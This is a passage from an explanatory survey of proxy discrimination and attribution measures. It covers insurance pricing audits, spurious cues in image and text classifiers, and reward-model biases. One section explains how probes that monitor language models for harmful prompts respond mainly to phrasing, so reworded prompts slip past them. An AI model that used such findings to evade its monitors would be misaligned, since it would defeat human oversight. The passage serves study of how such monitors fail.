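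Lindholm and colleagues call μ(x, d) the *best-estimate price* and μ(x) the *unawareness price*. The unawareness price involves no inference about D if the groups have the same shares at every x, because X then reveals nothing about D. It also involves none if μ(x, d) is the same for every group, as with the genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, because guessing D then doesn't change the prediction.

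An insurer can remove the inference by using group weights that don't vary with x, for example each group's share of the whole portfolio. This produces a *discrimination-free price*, Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d). If the two groups in the example are equally large, the price is £500 in both postcodes. The insurer needs data on D to calculate the group costs, but doesn't need to know the group of the person asking for a quote.

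### Two prices with the same indices

Lindholm and colleagues work through an example in which X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is 0 or 1, and the chance that D is 1 equals X. The best-estimate price is

μ(X, D) = ½ + X + D

An accurate model without access to D replaces it with its expected value given X, which is X, so the unawareness price is ½ + 2X. With a fixed weight of ½ for each group, the price is 1 + X. Both prices average 1.5, but half of the unawareness price's slope comes from inferring D.

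The variance-based indices are the same for both prices. The average X is 1/3 in one group and 2/3 in the other, so the variance between groups is 1/36. The total variance of X is 1/12, so D predicts one third of it. Multiplying X by 2 and adding a constant doesn't change this ratio, so for both prices D has a first-order index of 1/3 and X has an index of 1.

The same is true of any other measure that ignores the scale of the output, including Shapley effects and correlations. The gradient differs, since it is 2 for one price and 1 for the other, but an auditor can't tell which slope is justified without knowing how claims vary with X within each group. For example, if claims averaged ½ + 2X in both groups, the steeper price would involve no inference.

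### Distance from the nearest price without inference

Lindholm and colleagues build their measure of proxy discrimination from this comparison. They start with the set of prices that they regard as free of it:

c + Σ_d v_d μ(x, d)

Here c is a constant, and the weights v_d don't depend on x, are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. The constant allows for a flat price, which can't discriminate because everyone pays the same, and for mixtures of a flat price with a discrimination-free one.

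The measure, PD, is the average squared distance from the actual price π to the nearest price in this set, divided by the variance of π:

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ_d v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X))

In the example, every price in the set is a straight line in X with slope v₀ + v₁, which can't exceed 1. The closest such line to ½ + 2X has slope 1, and the remainder also has slope 1, so PD is Var(X)/Var(2X) = 1/4. For 1 + X, there is no remainder and PD is 0.

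Without the cap on the weights, total weights of 2 would reproduce ½ + 2X exactly, and PD would be 0. The cap also lets the measure detect prices that exaggerate the role of X. For example, the price 3X has the same average as the other two but a PD of 4/9.

PD also distinguishes the two insurers in the postcode example, which both use the score f = X. If claims depend on road danger, μ(x, d) = x, so the score is in the permitted set and PD is 0. If claims depend on ethnicity, μ(x, d) = d/0.9, which doesn't vary with x, so the permitted set contains only flat prices and PD is 1.

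### Weaknesses of the measure

Lindholm and colleagues say that multiplying every price by a positive number doesn't change PD. Their example contradicts this, because 3X is 1.5 times the unawareness price, minus a constant, yet the two have PDs of 4/9 and 1/4. If the property did hold, PD couldn't distinguish ½ + 2X from 1 + X either.

A profit margin can make PD positive even when the insurer infers nothing. If an insurer adds a 20% margin to the discrimination-free price, it charges 1.2 + 1.2X. The part that the permitted set can't reproduce has a slope of 0.2, so PD is (0.2/1.2)² = 0.028. An auditor of quoted prices should therefore first rescale them so that their average equals the average claim.

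PD can also be zero when a price relies on inference. In a variant of the example, people with a high X are *less* likely to belong to the costlier group. The chance that D is 1 falls from 87.5% at X = 0 to 12.5% at X = 1. The unawareness price is then 1.375 + 0.25X, which is flatter than the discrimination-free price, 1 + X, because people with a high X get a discount for probably belonging to the cheaper group. PD is still 0 because the permitted set includes flattened prices.

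For unawareness prices, Lindholm and colleagues suggest a stricter version with no constant and weights that sum to exactly 1. The stricter version detects the inference in this variant, but its value is 9, so it is no longer a share of the variance.

The auditor must also estimate μ(x, d) for every group at every x, which becomes harder as the proxy gets stronger. In the original example, only 5% of people with X = 0.95 have D = 0, so the estimate of their costs depends on few cases or on extrapolation. If X determined D completely, the auditor would have no data on the other group's costs at any given x. Missing records of D are easier to handle. Lindholm and colleagues cite their earlier work on a neural network that estimates the group costs when D is known for only some policies.

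### The motor insurance study

Lindholm and colleagues applied PD to a motor portfolio from around the turn of the century, supplied by a large multinational insurer. The data cover 165,511 years of exposure (a policy in force for six months counts as half a year) and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded each policyholder's ethnicity in one of five codes but did not use it for pricing. Policyholders with code 1 averaged 0.36 claims a year, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for the other codes.

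The researchers used neural networks to estimate three prices:

| Price | First-order index of ethnicity | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate, with ethnicity as an input | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unawareness, without ethnicity | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

The discrimination-free price's index is still about five sixths of the unawareness price's. Most of the relationship between price and ethnicity in this portfolio therefore doesn't depend on inferring ethnicity. It exists because ethnic groups differ in age, vehicle and location, which are also related to claims within each group.

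A PD of 0.00277 means that the unawareness price typically differs from the nearest permitted price by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices (the square root of 0.00277 is 0.053). Lindholm and colleagues consider this substantial, based on a comparison with the effect of deliberately distorting the model. This PD is an overall average, and the value was highest for drivers with code 1 aged about 20. For some policyholders with code 1, the price was too high by up to 0.06 claims a year, compared with a portfolio average of 0.25.

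To find the inputs responsible, the researchers took the gap Λ between the price and the nearest permitted price, and calculated how much of its variance each input predicts:

PD_i = Var(E[Λ|X_i]) / Var(π)

The largest contribution came from an input the paper calls covariate 17, because the insurer wanted its name kept secret. The third of its five levels applied to 17.1% of policyholders with code 1 but to at most 1.8% of those with any other code. Weighting these percentages by exposure suggests that about two thirds of the policyholders at level 3 had code 1, although code 1 made up only 9% of the portfolio. The largest individual gaps were also at level 3.

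### Can an input reduce proxy discrimination?

Because the PD_i values of correlated inputs overlap, Lindholm and colleagues also used the Shapley formula to divide PD among the inputs. Covariate 17 again ranked first. Covariates 11 and 18 had negative shares, which Lindholm and colleagues interpret as evidence that these two covariates reduce proxy discrimination, possibly because they lie between ethnicity and claims.

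The formula doesn't support this interpretation. It defines Shapley effects for the gap Λ, and exact Shapley effects can't be negative, because adding an input to a set never reduces the variance that the set explains.

The negative values must therefore come from the approximations. A single neural network estimated E[Λ|X_S] for every set S of inputs, and KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values by regression instead of calculating every term. If the network fits a large set less well than a smaller one, the estimated variance can fall when an input is added. Covariates 11 and 18 may still reduce proxy discrimination, but testing this would require refitting the prices without them and checking whether PD rises.

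### Association plus influence

An earlier definition uses no outcome data. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for proxies inside a linear model β₁X₁ + … + β_nX_n. They define a *component* as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + α_nβ_nX_n

where each α is between 0 and 1, so a component can include all, part or none of each term. A component counts as a proxy if it exceeds chosen thresholds on two measures:

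- *Association* is its squared correlation with the protected attribute.
- *Influence* is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

Including parts of terms matters because a mixture such as 0.7β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ may exceed both thresholds when neither term does so alone. There are infinitely many such mixtures, so Yeom and colleagues treat the search as a geometric problem, representing each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The association between two variables is the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. Components that are associated strongly enough with the attribute lie within a cone around it, and the most influential one is the longest arrow in that cone.

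Finding the longest arrow exactly can be difficult, so the paper also gives a faster search that adds up the lengths of the separate terms. Because this total is never less than the length of their sum, the faster search may report a proxy where there is none, but if it finds nothing above the thresholds, the model contains no proxy by this definition. Both searches took less than a second in the experiments.

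One study trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. It defined the protected attribute as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73. A component combining 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked inputs one at a time would have underestimated how well the model could reconstruct racial make-up.

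The model's predictions had an association of 0.65 with the attribute, compared with 0.48 for the actual crime rate. Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the whole model, but other terms cancelled most of it.

Yeom and colleagues want to detect components that cancel out, because a developer might hide discrimination by adding an offset. In their example, someone "repairs" a racially biased policing model by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages are equal. The other members still get inflated scores, and the original biased model remains a component of the repaired one.

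But cancellation can also be harmless, as in the diagnostic model x₁ − x₂, whose output is independent of the patient's sex. Its component −x₂ has an association of 1 with sex and an influence of 1, so this definition would flag it at any threshold. The definition also gives the same result for the prices ½ + 2X and 1 + X, because each price as a whole has an association of 1/3 with D and an influence of 1.

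### Coefficient-shift tests

A simpler way to use outcome data is to run two regressions. The auditor first regresses claims on the suspected proxy and other risk factors, then adds the protected attribute and checks whether the proxy's coefficient changes. In the example with ½ + X + D, the coefficient of X is 2 without D and 1 with it. The test would also distinguish the two insurers in the postcode example.

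This version tests whether an accurate model trained without D would infer D. It doesn't test the price a company actually charges, so the auditor still has to compare that price with the coefficients. PD makes this comparison directly and doesn't require linear relationships.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) runs the test with the price as the outcome instead of claims, which changes what a shift means. A shift now appears only if the regression fails to capture how the company sets its prices and the part it misses is related to D. If the price is ½ + 2X or 1 + X, a regression on X fits it perfectly, so adding D changes nothing and the shift is zero in both cases.

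Huang and Hooker used liability premiums that ProPublica collected from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The suspected proxy was the average claims cost in the zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of the residents were not white. After the researchers controlled for claims cost and for location in Chicago, premiums in the majority-minority zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher, depending on the insurer. An industry body had already objected to ProPublica's analysis because average claims cost is only a rough guide to the risk each insurer calculates.

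The study's main contribution is a correction to the standard errors. The usual method treats the coefficients from the two regressions as independent. But both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients rise and fall together across samples, and the shift from one to the other varies much less than the usual formula implies. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average. The shift was significant for none of the 34 insurers with the usual formula and for all of them with the corrected one. For 16 insurers, the shift was also more than 10% of the original coefficient, the study's threshold for calling it proxy discrimination.

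The general point about shared data is right. The exact significance levels are less certain, because the paper's variance formula for a single coefficient uses the regression's residuals, while its formula for the shift uses the prices themselves.

There is a bigger problem with calling these shifts proxy discrimination. In ordinary least squares, with the same controls in both regressions,

shift in the proxy's coefficient = (coefficient of D) × (slope of D on the proxy, given the controls)

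The slope depends only on the zip codes, which are nearly the same for every insurer. The shift should therefore be a fixed multiple of the coefficient of D, the price gap that the researchers had already measured. The main results table confirms this. For all six insurers in it, the shift divided by the gap (both on a logarithmic scale) is between 0.092 and 0.093. The test therefore adds almost no information to the price gap, which can't show on its own whether the insurers infer race or use legitimate risk factors missing from the data.

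### Making prices insensitive to the attribute

*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) proposes a pricing method in which the insurer first estimates a claims model using all the data, including D. The insurer then measures the premium's *sensitivity* to D, which is how fast the premium changes when every value of D increases by a small percentage and everything else stays the same. If the sensitivity isn't zero, the insurer adjusts the outcome probabilities for people with inputs x until it is. The adjusted probabilities must stay as close as possible to the real ones and leave the expected claims cost at x unchanged, so that no group of customers subsidises another.

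Because the method must preserve expected cost, it also preserves the inference. If the premium is just the expected claims cost, it must remain μ(x), the unawareness price. In the example, a customer would still pay ½ + 2X. The method can change only premiums that include a further charge, such as one for the risk of very large losses. In one illustration, Miao and Pesenti add 0.2 times the average loss in the worst 10% of cases.

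The sensitivity also depends on how the insurer codes the groups. If claims rise by β for each unit of D, the sensitivity of the expected cost is β × E[D|x]. With groups coded as −1 and 1, this is zero at any x where the two groups are equally common, but with codes of 0 and 1, it is zero only where nobody belongs to the group coded 1. Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that such codes are often arbitrary.

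Miao and Pesenti compare their premiums with what they call the discrimination-free premium, but the formula they print for it weights the groups by P(d|x), the group probabilities inferred from x. Lindholm and colleagues' version replaces these probabilities with fixed weights. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research, so their method doesn't yet address proxies.

Of the methods that can audit an existing price, only PD distinguishes the two prices in the example:

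| Method | ½ + 2X | 1 + X | Uses claims data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of D | 1/3 | 1/3 | no |
| Association and influence (Yeom and colleagues) | 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 | no |
| Coefficient shift with prices as the outcome | 0 | 0 | no |
| PD (Lindholm and colleagues) | 1/4 | 0 | yes |

### What regulators in Colorado and New York have proposed

Huang and Hooker write that Colorado and New York now require companies to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate. They cite a 2023 draft regulation and a January 2024 proposal, neither of which was binding in that form. Colorado's draft covers life insurance underwriting. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address if they had no record of it, then test whether approvals and premiums differ by race. A statistically significant difference would fail the test if it exceeded 5 percentage points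 in approval rates or 5% of the average premium. The draft also includes a coefficient-shift test for non-traditional variables, but the outcome is approvals or premiums, so the test has the weakness described above. Under New York's proposal, insurers would identify the variables that cause differences between groups and show that these variables don't serve as proxies that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The proposal lists several measures of disparity but doesn't settle whether insurers should control for legitimate differences in risk.

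### The causal objection

Lindholm and colleagues deliberately define proxy discrimination without causal assumptions, as a form of omitted-variable bias in which X takes on part of the predictive power of the missing D. The objection is that D may itself be a proxy for something else.

Suppose everyone in group 1 drives to work and nobody in group 0 does, and that commuting causes the extra claims. The best-estimate price is still ½ + X + D, and the PD of the unawareness price is still 1/4. Yet the insurer could describe its model as using X to infer commuting, which is a legitimate risk factor. If commuting and group membership didn't match perfectly, the auditor could test this by recording who commutes. Once the claims model included commuting, D would make no further difference to expected claims. PD therefore depends on which risk factors the auditor has recorded. In the motor study,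 for example, the auditor can't tell from the data why policyholders with code 1 made more claims.

The non-causal definition has a reasonable defense. If commuting and group membership don't match perfectly, some members of group 1 don't commute, yet they still pay more under the unawareness price because their X is typical of their group. The insurer could avoid this by asking customers whether they commute. An auditor can also calculate PD without knowing what causes the claims, which may be impossible to determine from an insurer's data.

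The causal objection also applies to prices that pass the test. The price 1 + X has a PD of 0 because X predicts claims even within a group. Suppose X measures road danger, and landlords in areas with safe roads have turned away members of group 1. Their higher X then results from discrimination, and some causal definitions would count its effect on their premiums as discrimination too. Under PD, any cost difference within a group counts as a legitimate basis for the price, whatever its cause.

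Yeom and colleagues are stricter and treat any association with the protected attribute as suspect. They contrast this with Kilbertus and colleagues, who assume a causal model and consider only causal links between the attribute and the output. But Yeom and colleagues also rely on causal judgements when they let an auditor exempt an input whose use is justified, for instance because it directly causes the outcome. They tried this on a linear approximation of a Chicago police score that rates people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Before any exemption, the strongest component had an association with race between 0.06 and 0.07. After they exempted gang membership as a plausible cause of involvement in violent crime, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. About half of the measured association therefore depended on a causal assumption that the audit could not test.

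## Hazardous attributes, images and text

A hazardous attribute is a dangerous property, such as the toxicity of a chemical or the presence of cancer in a scan. A model that should detect a hazard may instead react to a harmless cue that usually accompanies it. For example, a toxicity model might flag any compound with a chemical fragment that happened to be common among the toxic compounds in its training data, and miss toxic compounds that lack it. A model may also use other inputs to infer a hazard that it is barred from using. Suppose a company ranks pesticides by predicted effectiveness and withholds their toxicity to humans from the model. If toxic compounds tend to be more effective, the model may still favour them because of related properties, such as how easily they dissolve in fat.

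The pesticide model has the same problem as the insurer's model in the postcode example, with toxicity in place of ethnicity, so an auditor can use the same measures. The auditor would want the first-order index of toxicity to be low. For a detector, the index of the hazard should be high, but a harmless cue that correlates with the hazard can also make it high.

### A cue that usually accompanies the hazard

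Suppose a classifier scores items 0.9 when a cue is present and 0.1 otherwise. Half of all items have the cue, half are hazardous, and the cue and the hazard agree in 95% of items, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The average score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 for hazardous items and 0.14 for harmless ones. Both averages are 0.36 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.36² = 0.1296. Every score is 0.4 from the mean, so the total variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The first-order index is therefore 1 for the cue and 0.1296/0.16 = 0.81 for the hazard, although the classifier responds only to the cue.

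We can compare this classifier with one that responds only to the hazard and one that gives the two equal weight:

| Items in 1,000 | Cue | Hazard | Score from cue only | Score from hazard only | Score from both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25 | yes | no | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 25 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 475 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first-order index of the hazard is high in all three cases, at 0.81, 1 and 0.95 respectively. The three classifiers give identical scores to 950 of the 1,000 items, so only the other 50 show which variable drives the score.

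Fifty items are too few for a precise estimate. If a classifier flagged 40% of the 25 harmless items that have the cue, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 such items, and an auditor would have to label nearly 15,000 ordinary items to find them. Labelling errors make the estimate even less reliable. If 1% of the hazard labels were wrong, about ten items would falsely appear to be disagreements, in addition to the 50 real ones.

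It is usually easier to create the missing cases, for instance by erasing the pen marks from an X-ray and running the model again. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) formalises this kind of test with pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. If the prediction changes in at least 1% of pairs, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one where it changes. Such a change establishes functional reliance on the pen marks without any hazard labels, as long as the erasing itself leaves no trace.

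### Why pixels and words make poor units

An image classifier takes individual pixels as inputs, but objects such as pen marks and tumours cover many pixels. The pixel at a given position may show bone in one X-ray and background in another, so its index across many images does not measure the importance of any object. Neighbouring pixels also predict one another closely, so each pixel in a hospital tag can have a total index near zero even if the tag determines the diagnosis. A similar problem arises with text. Du and colleagues point out that a word may appear redundant under conditional importance because the surrounding text predicts it, even when the word contributes to the model's prediction.

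Other properties have no single location. A skin lesion's asymmetry depends on its whole outline, and a patient's age may show in many small details. Lighting and weather, which Haufe and colleagues give as possible suppressor variables in image classification, affect the entire picture.

### Indices for patches of an image

One solution is to use larger regions. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) calculate Sobol' indices for the parts of a single image. They divide the image into an 11-by-11 grid, make many copies with each of the 121 patches darkened by a random amount, and run the model on them. A patch's index is the share of the variation in the score that comes from darkening it. With 32 samples per patch, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 model runs.

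To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked parts first and measured how fast the model's score fell. On a ResNet50V2 image classifier, the method scored 0.121 and integrated gradients scored 0.123, where lower is better. The method did less well on film reviews. With the language model BERT, it scored 0.662, while removing one word at a time scored 0.531. The researchers attribute this to their random masks, which deleted about half of the words in each review. With far fewer deletions, the method's score improved to 0.527.

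In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) replace variance with a kernel measure of how strongly the model's output depends on whether a patch is hidden. Their method is up to eight times faster than the best earlier black-box methods, and can also find patches that matter only in combination.

Both methods alter each patch independently of the others, so the dependence in the title is not the correlation between features in the data. A hospital tag that drives the score would get the same index whether it accompanied the disease in 95% of images or in 50%. Patch indices therefore measure functional reliance, as gradients do, but over larger changes. An auditor can use them to locate a cue but not to determine what it stands in for. The altered images also look unlike any real ones, so the methods rely on extrapolation.

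### Indices for labelled concepts

To measure carried information, the auditor can label each image for the cue and the hazard and treat the labels as variables. The auditor can then compute the first-order index from group averages, as for ethnicity. If several cues occur together, such as a hospital's tag and its type of scanner, the auditor can combine them into one variable. The labels usually won't explain all of the variance in the score, because the rest of the image also affects the score.

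The most useful comparison is how much each label adds once the other is known. The cue adds 0.19 and the hazard adds 0 for the classifier that responds only to the cue. These figures are reversed for the classifier that responds only to the hazard, and each label adds 0.05 for the classifier that weights them equally. All these differences come from the 50 items where the cue and hazard disagree.

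Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in a study of skin cancer, *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They tested whether labelled features were related to a classifier's output among images with the same diagnosis. They ran three statistical tests and counted a feature as used if at least two were significant at the 1% level. They examined 23 outputs, eight of which came from a single ensemble.

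| Feature | Outputs that count as using it |
|---|---|
| Coloured patches next to the lesion | 22 of 23 |
| Patient's age | 20 of 23 |
| Irregular border, a medical criterion | 15 of 23 |
| Patient's skin colour | 14 of 23 |
| Asymmetry, a medical criterion | 9 of 23 |
| Patient's sex | 4 of 23 |
| Orientation of the lesion in the image, a meaningless check | 0 of 23 |

The coloured patches are a dangerous cue because, in the archive that supplied the data, every image with a patch shows a benign lesion. A classifier might therefore mistake a melanoma for a benign lesion when the image contains a patch. Age was never an input, but Reimers and colleagues suggest that a network can estimate it from details such as body hair.

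"Usage" is too strong a word for some of these findings. The test is the equality-of-odds criterion discussed earlier, with an image feature in place of the protected attribute. It does separate the classifiers in the worked example, because among equally hazardous items, only the score that responds to the cue varies with it. But, as with the two insurers, failing the criterion does not prove proxy use, since age might be related to the output only through another feature, such as lesion size. The test also gives only yes-or-no answers, and with around 10,000 images even a weak relationship can be statistically significant.

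Neither Reimers and colleagues nor the studies of language models below calculate Sobol' indices or Shapley effects for their labels. The indices given here for hazards are therefore based on arithmetic and on the analogy with protected attributes. The analogy is sound for carried information, because the formulas are the same whatever the label means. There is less reason to assume that the indices would be accurate in practice, because the labels depend on people's judgement, and people may disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

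### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

An auditor can label a cue only after thinking of it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the cue is unknown. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted the model as reliant if its prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In the normal models used for comparison, predictions switched less than 10% of the time.

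When the hand X-rays contained the tag, gradient maps from models that relied on the tag resembled a map of the tag alone, with a similarity of 0.65. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. But the normal models' maps of the same X-rays scored 0.56, so the tag stood out whether or not the model relied on it. None of the gradient-based methods reliably revealed the blur.

The unknown cue is harder to assess. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on X-rays without the tag and concluded that the maps did not reveal the cue. But the gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak by the paper's own standard, so the maps did differ. The conclusion still seems right, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an auditor seldom has a normal model for comparison.

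They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions gave the reliant model a median rating of 4. Those who saw gradient maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. With TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user names, the median was 3 without a warning and 2 with one, the only clear rejection. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to evaluate explanations and argued that some of them may detect unknown cues after all.

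### Probes for harmful prompts

Researchers have since found similar problems in tools for monitoring language models. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, for example to recognise harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several language models and obtained over 98% accuracy on test prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%, which suggests that surface features were enough to classify the prompts.

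They then created prompts with the cue but not the hazard. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o also reworded these harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing. The results for one dataset, AdvBench, were:

| Language model | Harmless prompts flagged, original phrasing | Harmless prompts flagged, new phrasing |
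|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 76% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 74% | 0.2% |

Every flag in this table is a false alarm. For Llama, phrasing changed the share of harmless prompts flagged by 75 percentage points. The probe flagged nearly all of the original harmful prompts, so with phrasing held fixed, harmful content raised the share flagged by only about 20 points. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a dataset largely written by a language model, and GPT-4o's rewording may have made the prompts resemble it, which could explain part of the effect of rewording.

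The probes also missed hazards without the familiar cue. When Wang and colleagues trained them on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These failures show that a probe may not find a language model's internal representation of harm if its training data contain an easier cue, but they don't show that the model lacks one.

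Better training data can remove particular cues. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains toxicity probes on pairs of texts about the same topic, so topical keywords can't distinguish the two texts. The paper claims that this strictly isolates the intent to harm, but phrasing may still differ within each pair, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much phrasing can matter. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about deception probes, which may respond to peculiarities of the dataset.

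In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well accompanying features can replace a concept in an image network. They trained a probe for each of 148 concepts, such as horses, and then trained a second probe to recognise images that the first had wrongly flagged as containing the concept. The second probes had seen no labelled examples of the concept, but they identified it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some of the wrongly flagged images may have contained lookalikes, such as animals that resemble horses, so this accuracy may not all come from background cues.

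Labeling concepts with probes saves effort but can hide a classifier's reliance on a proxy. In the worked example, a probe for the hazard might learn the cue instead. The auditor's "hazard" label would then be identical to the cue, the label's first-order index would be 1, and a classifier that ignored the hazard would appear to detect it perfectly.

### Text classifiers and reward models

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues in text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and writes each one as a short program that can check any text. The method then applies three tests:

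1. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in the data, and repeats the test on separate data.
2. It looks at texts in which the pattern is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
3. It has a language model edit out the pattern without changing the meaning, and measures how far the predicted probability falls.

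The first test examines only the data. It can show that "never" is associated with contradiction in a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, but not that a classifier relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns by editing the text and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the classifier relied on.

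They also used the patterns to retrain a classifier of toxic comments. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of toxicity label and demographic group was 70.1%, the same as when people labelled the groups by hand. The second test has a safety gap because it checks for false alarms but not for toxic comments that the classifier misses when the cue is absent. When a text contains several patterns, the editor usually removes several at once, so one pattern's effect can be attributed to another. A stricter version for toxic comments removes one pattern at a time.

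Editing one attribute can also change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this for *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and guide its training. They edit each response twice, first to change an attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two edited versions. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o restored the initial vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

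Reber and colleagues compared double editing with the simple difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute. Across several leading reward models, the simple difference was much larger than the double-editing estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness. They suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of using the simple difference. The simple difference is still a valid measure of carried information, whereas double editing measures functional reliance. Double editing also assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length, because lengthening a response adds content and shortening it removes some.

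More recent work on reward models uses both approaches. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between a reward model's scores and the length of responses. This correlation doesn't show whether length itself or something that accompanies it raises the score. The paper also describes a model trained on pairs in which the preferred response was more polite and contained 37% more hedging words. The correlation between the model's preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26, although the preferred responses were also 29% longer and often had exclamation marks.

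*DynaCF* (2026) instead rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, and records how much the model's preference changes and whether it reverses. If no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. A cue that nobody can remove without changing the content therefore gets the same score as a cue that has no effect on the model's preference.

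## When correlated features leave the attribution undetermined

If a cue and a hazard occur together in every recorded example, we cannot tell from the records which one a model responds to. The same is true of two input columns that always match. Importance measures disagree in such cases because each fails to satisfy a different reasonable requirement.

### Three demands that conflict

An auditor might want an importance score to meet three demands:

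- *Unused inputs score zero.* If the output never changes when an input changes alone, that input gets no credit.
- *Only real data count.* The score depends only on the recorded cases and the model's predictions for them.
- *Some input gets credit.* If the predictions vary, at least one input has a non-zero score.

No score can meet all three requirements for every dataset: depending only on predictions for real data, giving zero to unused inputs, and giving credit to some input when predictions vary. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are equal in every record, and compare the models f = X₁ and g = X₂. They make the same prediction for every record, so they must have the same scores. The model f doesn't use X₂, so X₂ must score zero in f. Likewise, X₁ must score zero in g. Since the two models share their scores, both inputs score zero in both models. This violates the third requirement, because the predictions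 still vary from person to person.

Each family of measures avoids the contradiction by dropping one demand:

| Measures | Result for f = X₁ when X₁ and X₂ always match | Demand dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, free shuffling, accumulated local effects | only X₁ gets credit | only real data count |
| First-order indices, Shapley effects, cohort Shapley | X₁ and X₂ get equal credit | unused inputs score zero |
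| Total indices, conditional importance | both score zero | some input gets credit |

An auditor looking for proxies has to drop the first demand, because a protected attribute that the model never receives is an unused variable.

The proof applies only when the two features are exact copies. If their correlation is 0.99, the two models differ slightly on real records, and a score can meet all three demands. Proportional marginal effects meet them, but give X₁ all the credit in one model and X₂ all the credit in the other, even though the models' predictions are nearly the same. As the correlation approaches 1, an ever smaller difference in predictions determines which feature gets the credit.

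*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) treats such sensitivity as a fault. It proposes that as one feature becomes a copy of another, an explanation should approach the one we would get after merging the two. In the paper's tests, gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence were more stable. But a measure of dependence hardly changes when a model switches from one near-duplicate column to the other, so it can't show which column the model uses.

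### True to the model or true to the data

Specialists mostly disagree about whether to give up the zero score for unused inputs or the restriction to real data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f = x₁ with two inputs that always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a person with x₁ = 1, the output is 1 and the average is ½, so SHAP divides the remaining ½ between the inputs. The version of SHAP that conditions on observed feature values gives ¼ to each input. The version that sets the values gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂, which Janzing and colleagues consider the only correct answer.

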